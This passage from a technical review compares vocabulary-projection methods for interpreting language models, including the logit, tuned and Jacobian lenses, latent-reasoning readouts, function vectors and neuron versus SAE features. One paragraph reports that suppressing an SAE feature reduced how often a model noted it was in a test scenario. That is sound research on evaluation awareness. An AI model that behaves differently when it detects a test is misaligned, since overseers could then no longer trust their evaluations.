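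*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) extends projection to gradients, which determine how training changes the weights. For a text of n tokens, the gradient of a weight matrix is a sum of n terms:

δ₁x₁ᵀ + δ₂x₂ᵀ + … + δₙxₙᵀ.

Here xₜ is the matrix's input at position t, and δₜ is the error signal that training sends back to its output there. In a feed-forward layer, xₜ for the first matrix and δₜ for the second have the same length as the residual stream, so they can be projected onto the vocabulary. Katz and colleagues concluded that training imprints the layer's inputs on the key vectors and shifts the value vectors towards the embedding of the token the model should have predicted.

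Dar and colleagues had picked examples of readable attention heads by hand. Elhelo and Geva (2024) made the search systematic in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*. They start from the same table of token pairs and a list of pairs that share a relation, such as countries and their capitals. A head scores highly if its table tends to rank the capital near the top of the country's row. Computing these scores requires no text, but across 20 relations and six models they correlated with what the heads did when the models ran.

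The last of these tools labels the features of sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually label a feature by having a language model summarise the texts that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) showed that such labels often miss how the feature changes the model's output. Labels based on the feature's projected tokens, or on the tokens whose scores rise when researchers amplify the feature, captured this better. Combining input-based and output-based labels worked best overall. This result fits the key-value account, which separates trigger from content.

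### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for coordinate mismatch without training a predictor. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives, which records how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. At a given position, the final residual stream is the stream h at layer ℓ plus everything that later layers add. Its Jacobian is therefore

∂h_final / ∂h = I + ∂(later additions) / ∂h.

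The logit lens amounts to keeping only the identity matrix I. The J-lens includes the second term as well. It also counts the effect of h on later positions in the text, which attention carries forward. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues compute

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t.

The readout is softmax(U norm(Jh)), where J is the Jacobian averaged over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Ten prompts were enough to outperform the other two lenses. Averaging reduces noise, and it also isolates what a vector generally makes the model likely to output. A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes that general effect with how the model uses the vector in that prompt.

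Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, gives an example in which Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The J-lens shows "spider" partway through the layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

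Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six sets of prompts that require a hidden intermediate step of this kind. They also measured how closely each lens matched the model's own next-token probabilities.

| Lens | Vector it unembeds | Finding the hidden step | Matching the next-token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | h | Second | Second in most layers |
| Tuned lens | Ah + b | Worst | Best |
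| Jacobian lens | Jh | Best | Worst in most layers |

On one prompt with the answer "red", the J-lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red" at successively later layers. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onward, so it did not show the steps before it. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it produced fragments such as "vah". The J-lens beat the logit lens by a wide margin on four of the six sets and modestly on the other two.

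The J-lens directions also had more effect on the model. On the multi-step questions, removing the J-lens direction for the hidden step changed the output about twice as much as removing the corresponding logit lens or tuned lens direction. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the older lenses as largely useless for intervention. This is too strong if it extends to projection in general, since Geva's group had already reduced toxic text by choosing value vectors based on the vectors' word lists.

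Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation for why derivatives should work better than a fitted map in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), which Anthropic invited. A fitted map learns correlations. If the model is processing "basketball", later layers will probably compute related concepts, and the map will include those in its readout. A derivative measures only what would follow from a slight increase in the current vector. The same criticism applies to linear shortcuts, which are also fitted maps.

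The contrast is less sharp mathematically. By Stein's lemma, linear regression and the average derivative give the same map if activations are normally distributed and nothing else affects the output. Gurnee and colleagues point out that neither condition holds exactly in a language model. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a similar argument to relate the J-lens to the best linear readout, and works out how non-normal activations and non-linear layers make the two differ.

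In roughly the first third of the layers, J-lens readouts are noisy and mostly uninterpretable, much like those of the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues do not know why. Early layers may contain little that the model could put into words, or they may contain such content but be too far from the output for an average derivative to capture it.

The Anthropic paper credits the logit lens with the basic premise and the tuned lens with the idea of a separate linear map for each layer. The averaging of Jacobians comes from work by Hernandez and colleagues on how models relate subjects to their attributes. The paper connects to Geva's research through its analysis of weights. It traces the projection of learned directions back to feed-forward value vectors, where Geva's 2020 paper began, and adopts Dar and colleagues' approach to interpreting a model's components, inserting J before the unembedding.

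One of the components they read this way was a sparse autoencoder feature. The texts that activated it most were technical prose, including a passage on measuring the Hubble constant, so a label like "scientific writing" would seem to fit. The feature's J-lens word list contained "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". When the researchers suppressed the feature during an artificial test scenario, the number of runs in which the model remarked that the scenario was a test fell from 28 to 10 out of 50. As in the study of output-centric descriptions, the word list revealed an effect that was not apparent from the activating texts.

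### Independent tests of the Jacobian lens

Nanda's review includes a replication with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. They reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and prompts with typos. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which Nanda thinks could be due to their own errors or a weaker model. On multi-step factual questions, swapping the hidden step changed the answer, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. Their questions may have been too easy to require a separate step.

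Nanda accepts that the J-lens improves on the logit lens, but points out that most of the measured gain comes from counting effects on later tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues restricted the J-lens to effects on the current position, it scored only slightly better than the logit lens. Correcting the coordinates therefore explains less of the advantage than the usual description of the J-lens implies, though Gurnee and colleagues report that even the restricted version gives visibly better readouts in some earlier layers. Nanda expects the tool to be more useful for suggesting hypotheses about a model's behaviour than for confirming them.

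The gain was also small on Minerva-7B, the model studied in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026). That study looked for prompts on which the true answer was present inside the model but suppressed in its output. The J-lens detected 25 such prompts and plain projection detected 21. On the four prompts that only the J-lens detected, the true answer ranked 8th or 9th with the J-lens and between 17th and 21st with plain projection, so the difference arose partly because the study counted only the top ten.

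A single average Jacobian may also be too coarse. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* describes a variant that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and takes a weighted combination of the results.

The most negative result comes from a self-described beginner who tested the J-lens on two small versions of GPT-2. It was worse than the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token at all 11 layers tested in the smaller version, and at 22 of 23 in the larger. Fitting it on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. This agrees with Anthropic's own finding that the J-lens is the worst of the three at predicting the next token. The logit lens also works unusually well on GPT-2. The J-lens did worse at predicting each of the next five tokens too, which is harder to reconcile with the theory because it takes later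 positions into account, and that should have helped. But neither test involved a hidden intermediate step, which is where Gurnee and colleagues found the J-lens's advantage.

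## When does a vocabulary readout mislead?

The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens all end by ranking single tokens, and that step produces a list whatever the vector. A token's score is the inner product of the vector v with the token's row u in the unembedding matrix,

u · v = |u| |v| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between them. If v lies almost at right angles to every row, all the scores are close to zero. Sorting still puts ten tokens at the top, and their order gives no sign of how weakly they match.

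### Concepts without a token of their own

"The Space Needle" has no row in the unembedding matrix because GPT-2's tokenizer splits it into several tokens. At best, a readout can show one of those tokens or single tokens for related things. Many names, technical terms and long numbers have the same problem.

This limit matters more for latent reasoning models, whose intermediate steps exist only as vectors. Before answering, such a model feeds its final-layer vector back in as the next input several times. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), Dilgren and Wiegreffe studied versions of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with two methods, Coconut and CODI. They projected the vectors that these models produced while solving arithmetic word problems onto the vocabulary.

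In one problem, the task is to find how long Carmen spent on three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In the Coconut version of GPT-2, "30", "40" and "70" ranked first in the lists for three of the vectors, in that order.

To measure how often this happens, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept the top ten tokens for each vector and had a program search them for a complete solution, with every operand appearing before its result. Depending on the model, the search succeeded for 65% to 93% of the problems the model answered correctly and 24% to 36% of those it got wrong. As a control, they searched for solutions taken from five other problems with the same number of steps, and found at least one of the five only 2% to 8% of the time.

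These figures count any number in the question as an available operand. Without that allowance, the success rate on correct answers was 65% for the Coconut version of GPT-2 but only 8% to 17% for the other three models. The other models' lists usually contained the intermediate results but not the operands. Signs such as plus and times rarely appeared in any model's lists, so the search ignored them.

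In a second experiment, Dilgren and Wiegreffe did not use a known solution. They proposed steps that would produce the top number in each list, changed a number in the question, and checked whether the readout changed to match. They had to restrict this test to 460 problems in which every number was distinct and, because of the single-token limit, fitted into one token. For the Coconut version of GPT-2, they verified a full chain of steps in 93% of correct answers when at least one of three checks had to succeed, and in 67% when all three had to.

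Projection can recover a good deal of reasoning that never appears as text, but elementary arithmetic is an easy case because each step ends in a short number. Both training methods also used written solutions, which may have pushed the vectors towards words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that projection may not work on models that learn latent reasoning during pretraining.

When a readout has no token for a concept, related tokens often indicate it, as "iPod" and "iOS" indicated Apple in the Beats Music example. When they don't, Patchscopes can generate a phrase that describes the concept.

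### Directions that steer a model but have no readable content

A vector can also change a model's behaviour without projecting to any sensible words. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task without examples. To build one for naming capitals, Nadaf averaged the residual stream over 15 prompts with worked examples and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without them. Adding the difference to the residual stream on a new prompt makes the model more likely to name the capital.

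Steering sometimes worked where the logit lens could not find the answer, though Nadaf had expected it to fail in all such cases. The experiment covered 12 tasks on six models, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Steering counted as successful if its accuracy was above 10%, and the logit lens if, at its best layer, the answer was among the top ten tokens more than 10% of the time. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both methods succeeded in 58, only steering in ten, only the logit lens in three, and neither in one. In the most striking case, adding the function vector for capitals at layer 4 of the base Llama model gave 88% accuracy, while the logit lens never exceeded 5.6%.

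That gap overstates the lens's failure. Nadaf applied the logit lens to the model without the function vector, and the 5.6% came from layer 32, the last, where the lens gives the model's own next-token scores. The unsteered model was not about to name the capital, so its absence from the lens's output was accurate. The scoring was also stricter for the lens, which had to show the answer's first token in the next position, while steering counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the next five tokens.

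Projecting the function vectors themselves is a better test. Some vectors that steered the model with over 90% accuracy, on tasks such as forming plurals or translating English into Spanish, had top-token lists full of fragments like "deo" and "aber". On average, correct answers made up between 0.3% and 3.5% of the top 50 tokens, depending on the model. The vectors mostly didn't project to words describing the task either, although that was more plausible, since a single vector serves every input and could hardly contain each answer. One partial exception was the vector for giving a word's first letter. On the base Llama model, about 82% of its top tokens were single characters.

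Function vectors worked best in early layers, often between layers 2 and 8, whereas answers became readable only near the end. Nadaf concludes that the vectors act as instructions for later layers to carry out. Coordinate mismatch could also explain the meaningless lists, so Nadaf repeated the comparison with a tuned lens, which closed only one of 14 gaps (the paper counts ten in its main comparison). But this lens was weaker than the original tuned lens. It could rescale and shift each coordinate but not mix them, so it could not correct for a rotation.

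Nadaf then trained small non-linear networks to find the answer in the unsteered model's residual stream. They succeeded in five of the ten original cases. For capitals on the base Llama model, the answer was in the network's top ten guesses 39.6% of the time, so some information was present in a form that the unembedding matrix could not extract. Three of the other five cases involved naming an object's colour. The test is largely inconclusive for these, because ten guesses cover most common colours and a control network trained on shuffled answers did at least as well as the real one.

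*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) offers a reason why a model might keep its working content away from the vocabulary. Oskin trained nine 12-layer models the size of the smallest GPT-2 and analysed the five that trained successfully, projecting each component's output onto the vocabulary and measuring its angle to the model's final token scores. Attention outputs stayed between 75° and 96° from those scores in every layer. Feed-forward outputs stayed near 85° for most of the model and reached about 55° at the end.

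Oskin then took the vectors that attention copies between positions and rotated them 10° towards the final scores. This increased the model's prediction error 64 times as much as a random rotation of the same size. At 20° the ratio was 84. When each position kept its own rotated vector instead of averaging it with others, the ratio fell to almost 1. Oskin's explanation is that attention averages information from many positions, which would blur predictions together if the information already took that form.

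The experiment shows that the arrangement is useful to these small models, but it does not show that their intermediate vectors are unreadable. A vector at 90° to the final scores does not favour the final prediction, but its word list may still name something else, as "Mars" appeared before "red" in the J-lens example. Oskin's averages also cover ordinary text, whereas Geva's 2023 study found that on factual prompts the top token of an attention output was often the answer.

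Given Nadaf's and Oskin's results, an unreadable list is weak evidence that a vector does nothing. The J-lens may recover some of these delayed effects because it accounts for what later layers do with a vector. But its Jacobian is averaged over many prompts, so it may miss the effect of an instruction such as "give the plural", which has a different result for every word.

### Plausible labels and causal evidence

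A readable list can also mislead, because people are quick to see themes. In Geva's 2022 study, annotators found concepts even among the top tokens of random vectors. Picking good examples makes the problem worse, as with the attention heads that Dar and colleagues selected by hand. Some tools also filter their output. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, an improved J-lens that removes spurious tokens from the readout after computing it. The lists are then easier to use, but they look tidy partly because they were filtered.

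*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) places this problem in a wider pattern. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations. Using standard statistical methods, they found areas that appeared to respond to emotion, because they had tested many areas without correcting for chance.

In the paper's equivalent experiment for language models, researchers ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT model with random weights, which had learned nothing. They still found internal directions that correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the model's vectors did better than chance. Other researchers have used sparse autoencoders and circuit-search methods to obtain plausible explanations from random networks. The paper does not test vocabulary projection,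 so it does not estimate how often word lists mislead.

Its main recommendation is to run the same analysis on a system that lacks the supposed mechanism. The control could be a model with random weights, an early training checkpoint, or the original model with its residual stream randomly rotated before the readout. This need not take much computation. If a real result beats all of B random controls, the probability of that happening by chance is 1/(B + 1), so 20 controls bring it below 5%. Some work on projection already uses similar controls, with Geva's group using random vectors and Dilgren and Wiegreffe using solutions to other problems. Exploratory work is exempt because it is meant to suggest hypotheses, but many published word lists come with firmer claims.

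Passing such a test shows that a vector's content is not an accident, but it doesn't show that the model relies on the vector. Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked for this reliance before interpreting anything. They cut latent reasoning short on two sets of logic problems, and the models almost always gave the same answers, even with no latent vectors. Any reasoning read from those vectors would therefore have described steps the models did not need. On arithmetic the answers did change, but Dilgren and Wiegreffe still call their evidence correlational because they edited the questions, not the vectors.

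A readout counts as causal evidence only if researchers change the vector and observe the output. They should be able to predict the direction of the effect from the word list, and an equally large change to a comparable vector should not produce the same effect. Geva's toxicity test, with its randomly chosen comparison vectors, comes close to this standard. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because if two components can each produce an output alone, removing one leaves the output unchanged even if the model normally uses it.

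### Neurons or learned features

Geva's early papers also assume that a single neuron can be interpreted on its own. The main argument against this is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons. A space with d dimensions can hold only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but many more at almost right angles. If concepts are stored along these directions, they interfere little with each other as long as few are active at a time. Each neuron would then help represent several unrelated concepts, and its word list would mix them.

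Early evidence seemed to support this. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire recalls the best-known example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a one-layer language model on a 14-point scale of interpretability, and the median neuron scored 0.

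Such findings led many researchers to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE takes a vector x from the model and computes

f = ReLU(Ex + b), x̂ = Df + c,

where the function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the matrices E and D and the offsets b and c so that x̂ is close to x while most entries of f are zero. The list f is usually much longer than x, and each entry corresponds to a feature with its own column of D. That column is a vector in the model's space, so researchers can project it onto the vocabulary like a value vector, as PISCES does. An argument for SAEs is therefore an argument about what to project, not against projection.

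Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) proposed a unit between the two in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They collect a feed-forward layer's activations on many tokens in a matrix A, with one column per token, and approximate it as

A ≈ ZY, with no negative entries in Y.

Each column of Z is a feature, a weighted group of neurons that tend to be active together, and Y contains the strength of each feature at each token. Because the features are made of the model's own neurons, multiplying a column of Z by the matrix of value vectors gives the vector that the feature adds to the residual stream. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, these features steered the models better than SAE features did.

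Other researchers went back to single neurons. Ye and colleagues ran neurons and SAE features through SAEBench, a set of automatic tests designed for SAEs. These are their results for a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B:

| Test | SAE features | Neurons | Ten most active neurons per token | Untrained model's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting activity from a written summary | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
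| Detecting a concept from a few units | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Separating two correlated concepts | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Splitting one concept across units (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that SAEs offer little advantage. The last column weakens that conclusion, because an untrained model scores close to both neurons and SAE features on the first two tests. Tests that barely distinguish a trained model from a random one are unlikely to distinguish neurons from SAE features. On the third test, SAEs did about four times as well as neurons, though Ye and colleagues found its scores unstable. In their manual check, the clearest improvement came from transcoders, sparse networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer. The annotator saw no clear pattern in 23 of 50 transcoder features, far fewer than for neurons or SAE features.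 However, 66% of all the transcoder's features resembled none of the layer's value vectors, so some may be artifacts of the transcoder.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared feed-forward neurons with SAE features for circuit tracing, which looks for the internal parts that cause a particular output. They found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and used neurons to locate causal circuits. This supports treating neurons as units of computation, even when their value vectors don't project to sensible words.

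In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire examined neurons in much more detail. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many feed-forward blocks, or experts. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations in those experts to zero raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, when the comparison passages were random text. Random text is an easy comparison, since a description as broad as "cooking" would rule out most of it. In a harder test, the model simulated a neuron's activity token by token, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

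Cammarata's essay preliminarily estimates that in another model, Qwen3-32B, the share with one main job is roughly 90% when positive and negative activations are treated separately. Cammarata says the figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what qualifies as one job.

To test how far Goodfire's sparsity result extends, a group posting as inneratom-ai (2026) measured, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number grew from about 14,000 to 286,000. They also point out that Goodfire left one always-active expert untouched. If that expert is included, the Goodfire model keeps about 18% of its active neurons rather than 7.8%. Even if each neuron is easy to describe, explaining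 a single prediction in a large model could involve hundreds of thousands of them.

Ye and colleagues, Tigges and colleagues, and inneratom-ai all measured when neurons are active or how many of them a model needs. Their results bear on Geva's key-value account, but not on the claim that value vectors can be read as words. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested that claim in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They read value vectors with the J-lens and checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.

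A neuron's effect on the output is not always clear from its inputs. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated, and an automatic description of the neuron's inputs does not mention "John", but in both cases the neuron pushes the prediction toward "John". Its activation is negative in both, so it adds the reverse of its value vector, and someone who read only the top of the vector's vocabulary list would miss the name.

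The 1% figure does not mean that neurons respond to only one kind of input, and it omits anything the J-lens cannot detect. For example, if a value vector also contained an instruction of the kind Nadaf studied, with no readable tokens, the readout would not show it as a second concept.

Shone and Dunlap also traced how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. So a fact can be spread over many neurons and still be readable, much as the 2023 recall study found related words building up around a subject.

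In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers steered open models with value vectors about as successfully as trained methods do. They chose the neurons using automatic descriptions, J-lens readouts and the passages that activated each neuron, so it is unclear how much the word lists contributed to the result.
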